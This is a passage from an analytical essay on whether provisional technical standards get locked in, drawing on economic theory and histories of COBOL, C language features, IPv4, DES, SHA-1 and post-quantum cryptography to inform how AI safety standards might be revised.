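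Liebowitz and Margolis count path dependence as a failure only when it is third-degree, meaning that people could have made a better decision given what they knew and what a change would cost. By this standard, keeping a keyboard that everyone regrets is the right choice if retraining would cost more than it saves.

Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that third-degree cases, in which the error was avoidable, are common, citing one of Arthur's own examples. The first user gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B's payoff rises faster as more people use it. If all users of a technology receive the payoff for its total number of users, B is better once there are more than thirty. Arthur concluded that the market would settle on A. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that people who know these figures and expect a large market will choose B from the start. If nobody knows the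 figures, choosing A is bad luck rather than a failure. The error is avoidable only if someone knows that B is better and fails to act on it.

Such a failure is hard to explain if someone owns the better technology, because the owner can subsidise early users and recover the money from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis recast the example as a contest between two landowners, each trying to attract 100 firms to their site. The owner of the better site could profitably spend up to 2,090 on incentives, while the other owner could spend no more than 1,450, so the better site should win.

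They also examined home video recorders, which economists had often cited as a case of lock-in. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Despite that lead, its rival VHS was outselling it within months of going on sale there in the summer of 1977, because the larger VHS cassette could record for longer.

This is a strong reply to the claim that markets regularly get stuck with inferior products. It applies less well to committees and laws. A standards body may sell copies of its text, but it does not collect the gains that users or the public would receive from a better standard, so it has no comparable reason to pay for a switch. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their conclusion to private markets and added that "In nonmarket contexts less is known."

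Their distinction is still useful for judging provisional compromises. A compute threshold is not an avoidable error if no better measure was workable when legislators adopted it. It would become one if evaluations improved enough to justify the cost of replacing it, but it stayed in place anyway. Lock-in is broader, since it also covers standards that people reasonably keep because switching costs too much.

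### Commercial stakes and slow committees

A committee can remove the problem of who goes first by choosing one standard for everybody, but this may take a long time. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, measured how much commercial conflict slows this process, using IETF records from 1993 to 2003, when the internet was turning from a research network into a business.

Simcoe notes that participants often favour a particular design because they hold patents on it, sell products that work with it or have a head start in developing it. Some delay is useful, since proposals improve while the committee deliberates. In his model, delay becomes excessive when the chosen design benefits its sponsor more than the other participants and the sponsor cannot compensate them cheaply, for example through technical concessions or easier licensing terms.

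According to the 2010 draft of the article, Simcoe collected 2,601 proposals that IETF working groups had revised at least once. He measured commercial interest by a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of organisations on a group's email list with .com or .net addresses. Private-sector participation rose by about 30 percentage points over the period.

Comparing more and less commercial groups directly could mislead, because a valuable subject might also be technically harder. Simcoe dealt with this by comparing the standards that IETF working groups publish with the documents they publish only as information or experiments. Both types go through the same process, but only standards receive the IETF's endorsement, so companies have much less reason to fight over the rest. If commercial participation slows standards but not the other documents, the cause is probably conflict over who benefits.

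Simcoe's main analysis covered 773 standards and 393 other documents. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the comparison documents. A 30-point increase would therefore add about eight months, for standards that took a little over two years on average. Alternative methods gave estimates between 4.2 and 12.3 days per point, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The effect was larger where innovation was faster, such as in application protocols. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took a further three to six months. Simcoe suggests this is because these authors are less able or less willing to make concessions.

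The main weakness of the comparison is that authors could move a contentious proposal off the standards track. Simcoe's checks suggested that, if anything, this made his main estimate too low. He did not establish whether the extra time was wasted or led to better standards.

Simcoe also measured how long committees take to agree on new standards, not how long old standards survive. But an old standard usually stays in force while a committee argues over its replacement, so conflict that delays the new one also prolongs the old one. Simcoe expects similar conflicts over certification programmes and codes of conduct, although the greater problem there might be poor compliance or the spread of competing schemes. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe found that letting a neutral outsider break deadlocks can improve the result, even if the outsider does not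 know which proposal is best.

### Which assumptions hold for a safety standard

Increasing returns are probably weaker for safety standards than for keyboards or network protocols, because a developer can test its model for dangerous abilities whether or not its competitors use the same test. Wider adoption still has some benefits: auditors learn the popular standard, buyers recognise its certificate, and results become easier to compare. Tests can also improve with use. The pressure to conform is strongest where a regulator or a large customer accepts only one standard.

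A more important difference is who bears the consequences. The users in Arthur's model, like the companies in Farrell and Saloner's, choose according to what each option is worth to them. A typist who picks a slow keyboard types slowly as a result, but a developer that picks a weak safety test saves money, while much of the harm from an unsafe model may fall on people who had no part in the choice.

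Suppose a developer values safety test A at 10 and test B at 8 because A is cheaper to run, but B would spare outsiders a harm worth 5. Counting everyone, B is worth 13 and A only 10. The developer still picks A, even with perfect information and no other users to imitate. Economists use the term externality for a cost that falls on someone other than the person choosing. An externality allows a worse standard to win without any increasing returns. If there are increasing returns as well, each developer that adopts A makes it harder to switch to B later.

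An externality weakens the argument that a standard must be good if it keeps its users, because a standard can satisfy developers and still serve the public badly. It also undermines the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis found in ownership, because the owner of a stricter test cannot recover its costs from people who avoided an accident without knowing it. Liability, insurance and damage to reputation make developers bear some of the harm, and the more they bear, the more a safety standard resembles an ordinary product. Liebowitz and Margolis also caution that problems private action cannot solve may have no solution at all, so an externality alone does not show that a regulator would choose better.

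Farrell and Saloner's conditions for a smooth switch look doubtful too. Developers do not have identical preferences, because a stricter test costs some of them more than others. They also lack complete information. A typing trial can give an answer within weeks, but the harms that AI safety standards are meant to prevent may be rare or may not have happened yet, so developers can reasonably disagree about whether a new test is better than the old one. This uncertainty keeps a bad test in use longer and makes it harder to prove that keeping it is an avoidable error.

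Simcoe's results probably carry over to AI in one respect, because companies that already sell AI products are helping to write the standards for them, and commercial stakes of that kind slowed the IETF. But his study covers conflict among participants in the process, and the people an unsafe model might harm often have nobody on the committee to hold out for a stricter text.

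## Do provisional choices last? Programming languages and internet addresses

Economic theory explains how a standard can survive when a better one is available, but not how often this happens. Programming languages offer some of the best evidence because their committees publish proposals and successive editions, which show when a feature was added, first officially questioned and removed. Internet standards have a similar record.

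Studying only famous failures would make every stopgap look permanent. The features that the first C standard labelled obsolescent in 1989 are a fairer sample, because they were chosen before anyone knew which would last. Comparing choices that lasted with those that soon disappeared may show what the survivors had in common.

### COBOL, a language for the next year or two

At the end of May 1959, about 40 people from government, computer manufacturers and large computer users met at the Pentagon to discuss a common programming language for business. A program written for one company's computer would not run on another's, so changing supplier meant paying to have the same programs written again. The attendees split the task among three committees, for the short, intermediate and long range.

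According to the official history in the National Bureau of Standards' *CODASYL COBOL Journal of Development 1968* (1969), the organisers told the short-range committee to take the best of three existing languages and produce one superior to all of them. The result was to be an interim language. Turley's slides on the language's history, *COBOL and Computer Science* (2017), quote a brief for an approach "good for at least the next year or two".

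In *The World's First COBOL Compilers* (Lawson and Bromberg, 1997), a talk by two programmers who worked on those compilers, Howard Bromberg said that members of the short-range committee expected their language to survive only a very short time and thought the long-range committee would do the lasting work. They could have asked for two years to design something better, but Bromberg believed nobody would have funded them. Manufacturers also fought for features that would make their own machines look best. The committee finished its specification in December 1959, and the US government printed it in April 1960.

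Accounts differ on what happened to the other two committees. *COBOL*, an online summary of a history by Jean Sammet, who helped write the specification, reports that the intermediate-range committee never became operational and that nobody formed the long-range one. Bromberg remembered that both "sort of disbanded". According to the National Bureau of Standards, part of the intermediate-range committee joined the long-range one in 1961, and the combined group produced two experimental languages in 1962. None of these accounts mentions a replacement for COBOL from either committee.

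In October 1959 the intermediate-range committee voted to base COBOL on FACT, a language that Roy Nutt had designed for Honeywell. FACT was technically superior in several respects, but it had no working version and was not designed to run on every maker's machines. Bromberg's employer, RCA, was already building a COBOL compiler, and he helped defeat the proposal so that RCA's work would not be wasted. The stopgap therefore had defenders with money invested in it months before it was published.

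Publication brought more investment. In December 1960 RCA and Univac ran the same COBOL program on their very different machines with only minor changes, and the Defense Department pressed manufacturers to supply compilers. The committees could still break compatibility at this point, and the 1961 version was not completely compatible with the first. But CODASYL, the organisation that ran the committees, declared that it aimed to make changes of an "evolutionary rather than revolutionary nature". COBOL became an American national standard in 1968. ISO and IEC published the latest edition in 2023, 64 years after the short-range committee began its work.

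Sammet later said that the short-range committee had expected the intermediate-range committee to have the time and resources for "a really good business data processing language". Turley also quotes her as being convinced that the short-range committee would have worked "quite differently" if it had known how long people would use the result.

COBOL was a stopgap that lasted, but it is only partly a case of lock-in. Shneiderman's 1985 article *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science*, based partly on conversations with 30 to 40 computer scientists and data-processing professionals, lists serious faults in the language. Every variable in the original version was visible to the whole program, so two programmers working together could accidentally use the same name for different things. A full stop ended a conditional statement, and people often missed it. Yet Shneiderman judged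 COBOL's influence largely positive, and later editions repaired some of the faults. The 1974 edition let programmers pass values to separate subprograms, and the 1985 edition added explicit markers for the end of a statement, amid a dispute over compatibility with old programs.

The basic design therefore survived, with continual repairs. The committee that everyone expected to hand over its work became the permanent one because it had a published language to maintain and, unlike the other two, users who needed answers.

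### Two features that C's committee kept

Bell Labs developed the C language in the early 1970s. An American committee finished the first standard in 1989, and ISO and IEC adopted it the next year. New editions followed in 1999 (C99), 2011 (C11), 2018 (C17, which mostly made corrections) and 2024. The 2024 edition is known as C23 because the committee expected to publish it in 2023.

The function `gets` reads a line of text that someone has typed or sent and stores it in memory. The programmer sets aside some space and tells `gets` where it begins, but has no way to tell it how large the space is. If the line is too long, `gets` keeps writing and overwrites whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who controls the input can use this to take over the program. The safer function `fgets` takes a limit:

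```c
char name[8];

gets(name);                       /* no limit: a long line overruns name */
fgets(name, sizeof name, stdin);  /* stops after seven characters */
```

The replacement, `fgets`, existed from the start and takes little effort to use, although it also stores the character that ends the line, which programmers then have to remove. In *Community 'deprecation' of gets(3)*, a post to a computer-history mailing list, segaloco (2026) points out that the 1985 System V Interface Definition, AT&T's specification for Unix, included a warning that too long a line "causes gets to break" and a recommendation to use `fgets`. An industry guide from X/Open carried the same note, but the manuals for two versions of Unix from that period did not. segaloco suspected that there were still earlier warnings, so the first one appeared in 1985 at the latest.

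In November 1988 the Morris worm compromised a sizeable share of the internet within a day. One way it spread was by sending an overlong line to a network service that read its input with `gets`. The C committee nevertheless included `gets` in the 1989 standard without marking it obsolescent. In its rationale for C99, the committee acknowledged that some people questioned whether the function belonged in the standard. It kept `gets` because programmers do sometimes control their input, and because the function was long-standing practice and therefore needed a specification.

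The committee formally declared `gets` obsolescent in 2007, in the third set of corrections to C99. In *On The Removal of gets()*, a short paper from the USENIX Association, Stoughton (2009) asked the committee to delete the function. By then, he wrote, production code had almost stopped using it, and it survived mainly in test suites. C11 omitted it in 2011, four years after the declaration. Most of the delay came earlier, in the 22 years between the first known advice against `gets` and the declaration.

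The second feature is the original way of defining a function, which programmers call "K&R" style after Brian Kernighan and Dennis Ritchie, whose 1978 book taught it. Bjønnes and Gustedt (2019), in *Remove support for function definitions with identifier lists*, a proposal to the C committee, give an example that returns the larger of two numbers. Here it is in the old style and then in the new one, which C borrowed from C++:

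```c
/* old style: names first, types afterwards */
long maxl(a, b)
long a, b;
{
    return a > b ? a : b;
}

/* new style, called a prototype */
long maxl(long a, long b)
{
    return a > b ? a : b;
}
```

The two versions do the same thing when called correctly but differ when a caller makes a mistake. C stores whole numbers in several sizes, and the `1` and `2` in `maxl(1, 2)` are of the ordinary size, `int`, while the function takes the larger size, `long`. With the new style, the compiler has the parameter types and converts the numbers. With the old style, the programmer has to make sure that the types match, and a mismatch can produce wrong results without any error message.

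In 1989 nearly all existing C code used the old style of function definition, and a standard that banned it would have made that code invalid. As a provisional compromise, the committee allowed both styles in the first edition but marked the old one obsolescent, which meant that the committee might later remove it. The old style stayed in the next three editions. In 2019 Bjønnes and Gustedt proposed removing it, arguing that programmers had phased it out everywhere, and the committee dropped it from C23.

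### What became of the whole 1989 list

The 1989 standard ended its description of the language with a short section on future directions, in which the committee labelled five features obsolescent, including old-style definitions. The other four did not become famous, so they help test whether the famous cases are typical.

The first was a limit on names. A program called a linker joins the files of a large C program by matching names. Some linkers of the 1980s looked only at the first few characters and ignored capitalization. The 1989 standard therefore guaranteed only the first six characters of a name, so a linker could confuse `total_cost` with `total_count`. The committee called such restrictions a "concession to existing implementations".

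The second concerned word order. Certain words in a declaration, such as `static`, normally come first, but C also accepts them later, as in `const static int limit = 10;`. The committee wanted them at the front.

The third was a function declaration with empty parentheses, such as `int f();`. It gave the compiler no information about what values the function accepted, though a newcomer might think it meant the function accepted none. The compiler therefore could not reject a call such as `f(1, 2, 3)`, whatever `f` needed.

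The fourth concerned passing the same array (a list of values in memory) twice to a function that works on two arrays. Compilers can produce faster code if they are allowed to assume that the two arrays do not overlap. By labelling overlap obsolescent, the committee kept the option of allowing that assumption later.

The table shows how long the committee took to settle each of the five, counting from 1989. It adds `gets`, trigraphs (substitute character codes), and "implicit int", a rule that let programmers omit the word `int` in many places. The last row is `export`, a C++ feature that almost no compiler supported. For features still in the latest edition of C, the count stops at 2024.

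| Feature | First in a standard | Formal notice | Outcome | Years from first standard | Years from notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-character, case-blind external names | 1989 | 1989 | Limit raised to 31 characters, with case, in 1999 | 10 | 10 |
| `static` and similar words out of order | 1989 | 1989 | Still obsolescent in 2024 | 35 or more | 35 or more |
| Empty parentheses that leave the parameters unspecified | 1989 | 1989 | Meaning changed to "no parameters" in 2024 | 35 | 35 |
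| Old-style function definitions | 1989 | 1989 | Removed in 2024 | 35 | 35 |
| The same array passed twice | 1989 | 1989 | Label withdrawn in 1999 | 10 | 10 |
| `gets` | 1989 | 2007 | Removed in 2011 | 22 | 4 |
| Implicit int | 1989 | None | Removed in 1999 | 10 | None |
| Trigraphs (in C) | 1989 | None | Removed in 2024 | 35 | None |
| `export` (in C++) | 1998 | None | Removed in 2011 | 13 | None |

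Three of the five features on the original list lasted at least 35 years after the committee first warned that they might be removed. The other two lasted ten years, the shortest time possible, because C had no new edition before 1999. The table therefore somewhat overstates the committee's hesitation, since editions come out about a decade apart and even a prompt decision looks like a long delay. But the committee kept old-style definitions in the 1999, 2011 and 2018 editions, and the time between editions cannot explain that.

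Five features are too few for a reliable rate, and the ones the committee labeled may not be typical compromises. The committee did not label `gets`, for instance, which was the most dangerous feature in the library. Still, the five vary more than the familiar stories suggest.

The six-character limit on names went quickly because C programmers didn't have to change their code. A program that kept to six characters remained correct when linkers had to recognise 31. The work fell to the makers of linkers, many of whom had already improved their products by 1999. By contrast, removing old-style definitions would have made every program that used them stop conforming to the standard. How easily a rule can be replaced therefore depends heavily on whether work done under the old rule still satisfies the new one.

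The committee also replaced one temporary limit with another. C99 guaranteed 31 characters and declared any limit below 255 obsolescent, and C23 still contains that notice. Such restrictions do little harm now, so few members have had a reason to spend meeting time on them. The word-order rule probably survives for the same reason. People would hardly notice if it disappeared, so its survival is weak evidence of lock-in.

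The label on the array rule turned out to be a mistake. C99 introduced a keyword, `restrict`, with which programmers can promise that two pieces of memory do not overlap. The committee then had no need to forbid overlap in general, so it restored the old usage to full standing.

Empty parentheses are the most surprising case. In 2019 Bjønnes and Gustedt left them alone because programmers still used them relatively widely and a change seemed to need much more preparation and discussion. The committee nevertheless changed their meaning after 35 years, while programmers were still using them, in the same edition that dropped old-style definitions.

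### An internet address chosen for an experiment

Every device on the internet needs a numerical address so that others can send it data. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that spread around the world, gives each address 32 binary digits, which allows 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion. The world has more people than that, and many of them own several devices.

Vint Cerf, one of the protocol's designers, recalled at a 2008 Google conference that engineers had argued for a year over whether addresses should have 32 bits, 128 bits or a variable length. Cerf, who was running the research programme at the US Defense Department's research agency, ended the argument in 1977 by choosing 32. He reasoned that 4.3 billion addresses were more than enough for an experiment, and that a production version would follow if the experiment worked. Instead, the experimental network "escaped" from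 the laboratory, as he put it, and businesses began to use it.

This closely resembles COBOL's origin. In both cases an argument threatened to delay the project, someone settled it with an answer that was good enough for the time being, and the permanent version never displaced the temporary one. However, the internet's engineers did produce a replacement, IPv6, which has 128-bit addresses. The IETF published its first specification in December 1995. The central pool of unallocated IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011. In 2025, 30 years after the specification, a little under half of Google's users reached its services over IPv6.

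The main obstacle is that a device with only an IPv6 address cannot exchange data with one that has only an IPv4 address unless something in between translates. An operator that adopted IPv6 early therefore had to keep running IPv4 as well, and could reach few additional devices by adopting it. Farrell and Saloner modelled this situation, in which the first to switch bear most of the burden.

In 1994 engineers proposed a second stopgap, network address translation, which lets a whole household or office share one public address. They described it as a short-term solution that could help until a protocol with larger addresses was ready. It worked so well that home routers almost everywhere still use it. Each operator that shared addresses had less reason to move to IPv6, so the stopgap's success prolonged the use of the older protocol.

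An earlier protocol change was much faster. On 1 January 1983 the managers of the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, switched it from an older protocol to the new Internet Protocol, though some sites took a few extra months. But the network had only a few hundred computers, and a single government agency controlled access to it. Nobody has had comparable power over the internet since businesses and households joined it.

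The internet address is a stronger case of lock-in than COBOL. An alternative with more addresses has existed for three decades, and the responsible body endorsed it, but the old version remains because switching is expensive. The original choice may still not have been an avoidable error in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense. Longer addresses would have made each message larger at a time when links were slow, and in 1977 Cerf had no good reason to expect billions of users.

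### Choices that did not last

Some provisional choices disappeared quickly. One was `noalias`, a keyword that the C committee added to its draft standard around the end of 1987 in an earlier attempt to handle overlapping memory. It would have told the compiler that a program had only one way to access a certain piece of data, so that the compiler could reorder operations to make the program run faster.

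Ritchie, C's creator, wrote to the standards committee in March 1988 to demand that it remove the keyword `noalias`. He argued that its rules were dangerous because a compiler could follow them and still break programs that looked safe. The committee removed `noalias` that year, before publishing the standard, and returned to the problem a decade later with the narrower `restrict`. Because no programs depended on `noalias`, Ritchie only had to persuade the committee.

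COBOL had a similar case. According to Shneiderman, the original description of the language included DEFINE, a feature that let programmers create abbreviations for longer pieces of code. It seems to have been the first such feature in a language of this kind, and computer scientists would probably have welcomed it. Nobody implemented it, and the committee eventually dropped it. The comparison is useful because DEFINE came from the same committee, under the same deadline, as the parts of COBOL that lasted.

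The C++ feature `export` took longer. C++ has templates, patterns from which the compiler generates versions of code for different kinds of data. Compilers normally need the full text of a template wherever a program uses it, which makes large programs slow to build. The 1998 standard included `export` so that programmers could keep the text in a separate file. Only one supplier, the Edison Design Group, built a working version, and its engineers found this far harder than the committee had assumed.

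In 2003 two committee members, Herb Sutter and Tom Plum, proposed removing the feature, partly because of that company's experience. The committee kept it then but voted to remove it in 2010, and the C++11 standard appeared without `export` the following year. The committee later reused the word for a different feature. Very few programs broke, because very few programmers had ever had a compiler that accepted the original feature.

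### Does adoption explain the difference?

At first sight, the provisional choices that lasted are the ones that were widely adopted. Manufacturers built compilers for COBOL, programmers wrote a great deal of code with old-style definitions, and businesses connected their networks with 32-bit addresses. By contrast, nobody had written programs that relied on `noalias` or DEFINE, and `export` had hardly any users. Stoughton, and later Bjønnes and Gustedt, also argued for removing a feature because people had already stopped using it, and in both cases the committee removed it after that had happened.

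Two exceptions in the table show that wide adoption is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to stay in a standard. Implicit int was common in 1989, but the C committee removed it at the first opportunity, without an official warning. `export` stayed in the C++ standard for 13 years with almost no users.

The contradiction largely disappears if we separate whether a feature stays in the standard from whether people use it. A committee controls its text, and members may delete a popular feature or decline to reopen an argument about an unpopular one. `export` stayed partly because some members still hoped that compilers would support it, and partly because the C++ standard had no major new edition between 1998 and 2011. Whether people use a feature depends on how much trouble it would be for them to use it or give it up. `export` never came into general use, but programmers went on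 using implicit int, and compilers went on accepting it, after the C standard dropped it in 1999.

Adoption also depends on quality. Programmers may have ignored `export` because it was badly designed, and COBOL may have spread because it was the best portable business language available in 1960. If so, the survivors lasted partly because they were useful, as defenders of stability would expect. The `gets` example weakens that explanation somewhat, because the standard kept the function for 22 years even though a better one existed all along and took little extra effort to use.

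The timing of adoption probably matters as much as its extent. CODASYL could break compatibility in 1961, when few COBOL programs existed, and the ARPANET's managers could change their whole protocol in 1983. In each case, the stopgap was easy to replace for only a few years. COBOL's planned successor was not ready in that time, and IPv6 came 14 years after the IPv4 specification.

For AI standards, this suggests looking at what people build on an early text before its first revision. Developers replace AI models far more often than banks replace their software, so few old models will depend on an old test. Contracts, audit procedures and laws that name the test would probably last longer than the models. Researchers may also want to keep a test so that they can compare new results with past ones. As with the limit on names, tightening a test would meet less resistance if earlier work still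 counted under the new rule. But a safety committee often cannot allow this, because a model that passed a weak test may not be safe.

### Why old code still compiles

As in C++, removing a feature from the C standard does not force compiler makers to drop it. Stoughton's proposal to remove `gets` noted that suppliers could still provide it for old code.

Compilers also support several editions of C at once. Programmers who use GCC or Clang, the two leading free C compilers, can add the option `-std=c89` to request the 1989 version of the language, and similar options exist for later editions. The compilers therefore still need the rules for old-style definitions, even though C23 no longer includes them. After the committee finished its technical work on C23, JeanHeyd Meneide, the project editor of the C standard, put the chance that GCC or Clang would remove the old definitions at "close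 to 0%", according to the developer news site DevClass. To remove them, the compilers' maintainers would have to drop the option for every edition before C23.

Maintainers of a programming language have little reason to remove support for an old style of code. The support already works, and removing it would anger users who still need to build old programs. Those users may have no staff who understand the programs, or may need to retest them after any change. Removal would be a heavy burden on a few users, while keeping the feature is a small burden shared among everyone.

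Compiler maintainers do change the default, meaning the behaviour programmers get when they request no particular edition. Programmers who have never read the standard therefore have to deal with a change only when they upgrade their compiler. In 2024, GCC 14 made implicit int an error by default, 25 years after the committee removed it from the standard. Earlier versions had accepted it with at most a warning. GCC 15 made C23 its default edition in 2025, and many older programs stopped building because C23 had changed the meaning of empty parentheses. Their maintainers had to correct the code or request an earlier edition.

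The committee's removal of `gets` does not protect programs that nobody recompiles. The GNU C library, which supplies basic functions on most Linux systems, hides `gets` from programs written for C11 or later but still contains the function, because programs compiled years ago need it. Any of those older programs that uses `gets` to read untrusted input is as vulnerable as it was before.

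## Does evidence of danger speed up revision? Encryption and workplace exposure limits

The Morris worm showed publicly in 1988 that `gets` was dangerous, and the C committee took another 19 years to mark the function obsolescent. Starting with rough safety standards and correcting them through use depends on committees revising them faster than that. Encryption and workplace safety standards both have histories long enough to test whether this happens. Researchers can often prove that an encryption standard has failed by breaking it in public, and a technical agency can then rewrite the text. Limits on airborne chemicals protect workers from diseases that may appear decades after exposure, and the US agency that sets them has to defend each change in court.

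### DES: twenty years from warning to proof

In January 1977 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, published the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to protect the government's unclassified data. IBM had designed it with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and banks soon adopted it too. DES scrambles a message with a secret key, and the same key unscrambles it. The key has 56 binary digits, so anyone who can try all 2^56 possible keys, about 72 quadrillion, can read the message.

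Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford University, had argued since 1975 that the key was too short. In 1977 they published a design for a machine with a million chips, each trying a million keys a second. It would try every key in about 20 hours, and on average would find the right one in half that time. They estimated that it would cost $20 million, which a government could afford. Experts at a 1976 Bureau workshop had thought that nobody was likely to build such a machine before about 1990.

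The Bureau had promised to review DES every five years, and it renewed the standard in 1983, 1988 and 1993. Before the 1988 renewal, the NSA wanted to stop endorsing DES and offer its own ciphers, with secret designs. Banks had built DES into their payment systems and objected that withdrawal would leave them without protection. In 1993 Michael Wiener, a Canadian cryptographer, published a design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in three and a half hours on average. NIST renewed the standard a few months later and said it would consider alternatives at the next review.

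Triple DES, an alternative that had existed since the late 1970s, applies the cipher three times with different keys. This makes it infeasible to try every key, but it takes about three times as much computing. Users who thought that only a rich government could break DES had little reason to do the extra computing.

Public demonstrations changed their minds. In January 1997 RSA Data Security, a company that sold other encryption products, offered $10,000 to anyone who could find a DES key. Volunteers pooled thousands of ordinary computers over the internet and found it that June. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a machine it had built for less than $250,000 to find another key in 56 hours.

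NIST responded fifteen months later, in October 1999, with an edition of the standard that allowed ordinary DES only in older systems and directed everyone else to triple DES. It withdrew the standard in May 2005, 28 years after Diffie and Hellman published their design. The demonstrations were only part of the reason, because NIST had started looking for a successor in January 1997, before anyone had won the prize. It published that successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in 2001, so users already had a replacement when it withdrew DES.

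Triple DES was itself a stopgap until AES was ready, but NIST allowed agencies to keep encrypting data with it until the end of 2023. That was 24 years after NIST recommended it, slightly longer than DES had lasted in good standing.

It is hard to say how much harm the delay did. The 1983 renewal may have been reasonable, since a key search still cost millions of dollars and the main alternative was slow. But an intelligence service that had built the machine Diffie and Hellman proposed would have kept it secret, so the absence of a known break before 1997 was weak evidence that DES was safe.

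### SHA-1: a deadline before the break

SHA-1, a hash function that NIST published in 1995, turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of 160 binary digits. Digital signature systems sign a file's fingerprint because that is quicker than signing the whole file. If someone can make a harmless file and a harmful file with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the harmful one.

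Finding a collision in the SHA-1 hash function by trial and error should take about 2^80 attempts. In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed about 2^69, roughly two thousand times fewer. That was still more than anyone could carry out at the time. NIST nevertheless told federal agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010. It had already published a replacement, the SHA-2 family, in 2002.

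In January 2011 NIST extended the deadline for agencies to the end of 2013, and much of the web was even slower to change. Websites prove their identity with certificates signed by other companies, and many of those signatures used SHA-1. Microsoft announced in 2013 that Windows would stop trusting such certificates, and Google said in 2014 that its Chrome browser would start warning visitors about sites that kept them. Site owners who had ignored the mathematical evidence against SHA-1 then had to replace their certificates or lose visitors. By the end of January 2017, Chrome had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from the public web.

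A month later, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published the first public SHA-1 collision, a pair of PDF files with different contents and the same fingerprint. Finding it took about nine quintillion computations, but anyone could download the files and check them in a second. The break could do little damage to the web because browser makers had already moved away from SHA-1.

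SHA-1 is the best case in the record for acting on a warning, but its users had already seen something close to a demonstration on an older hash function, MD5. In 2008 researchers used MD5 collisions to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. Browser makers therefore knew what a SHA-1 collision would allow before anyone had produced one.

SHA-1 is still in use. In December 2022 NIST told users to phase it out completely by the end of 2030, 25 years after the warning. Some of this continued use is harmless. A collision requires the attacker to prepare both files, so it does not help someone match a file that already exists, and many uses of SHA-1 depend only on such matching being difficult.

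### The move to post-quantum standards

DES requires both parties to already share a secret key. Public-key cryptography lets strangers agree on a key over an open line and sign documents. Its two main forms are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different problem and uses shorter keys. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly, but nobody has built one that large.

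SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, describes how the NSA's advice changed. In 2005 the agency urged users to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015 it told those who had not yet moved to avoid spending much on the change and to prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms instead. Organisations that had ignored the 2005 advice therefore avoided a migration. No carefully examined quantum-resistant standard existed in 2015, so NIST ran an open process to develop some and published the first three in August 2024. These algorithms run on ordinary computers but rely on problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve efficiently.

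*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out NIST's approach to retiring algorithms that are vulnerable to quantum computers. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that NIST will deprecate them after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. An executive order requires certain sensitive federal systems to switch earlier, by the end of 2030 for key agreement and the end of 2031 for signatures. NIST estimates that adopting the new algorithms throughout existing technology could take 10 to 20 years.

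The table compares the three cases.

| Standard | First serious warning | Public break | NIST's notice to stop | End of approval | Years from warning to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 1997 | 1999 | 2005 | 28 |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | 2017 | 2006 | 2013 for new signatures, 2030 for all uses | 8 for new signatures, 25 for all uses |
| RSA and elliptic curves, against quantum computers | 1994 | None | 2026 | 2035 | 41 |

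The older algorithms were the best available for most of those 41 years, so most of that delay is not lock-in. But waiting for a public break would be especially risky here, because an opponent can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once it has the machine. Bellovin points out that this matters most to those with very long-lived secrets, such as the NSA, which wants to keep some for 75 years or more.

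Preparation has still been slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined 24 agencies. Its *Quantum Computing* (2026) found that none had fully carried out three basic preparatory practices, partly because they lacked experts and a way to list where they used cryptography. GAO had sent the government a confidential version in September 2025, so some agencies may have improved since. A NIST official told CyberScoop that the agency's work queue would be much shorter if it had not recently lost staff.

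The warnings became more urgent on 2 December 2026, when the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms immediately, and to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites commonly use.

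Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained three days later that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. In its advice, the NSA still accepts RSA with long keys and some elliptic curves. Bellovin infers from this that an AI system has found a better attack on other curves but has made no progress on factoring.

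The announcements immediately led Anthropic and OpenAI to move the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also signed, backed the government's call to accelerate the transition. NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" it, starting with high-risk systems, and called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections.

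Official deadlines have moved less. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the dates were not optional, though some people may have thought they were. Whitehouse also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Much of that progress required no decision from ordinary users, because reputable services and automatic software updates delivered the new algorithms. A browser and a website can also negotiate which algorithm to use, so the old and new methods can coexist in a way that IPv4 and IPv6 addresses cannot.

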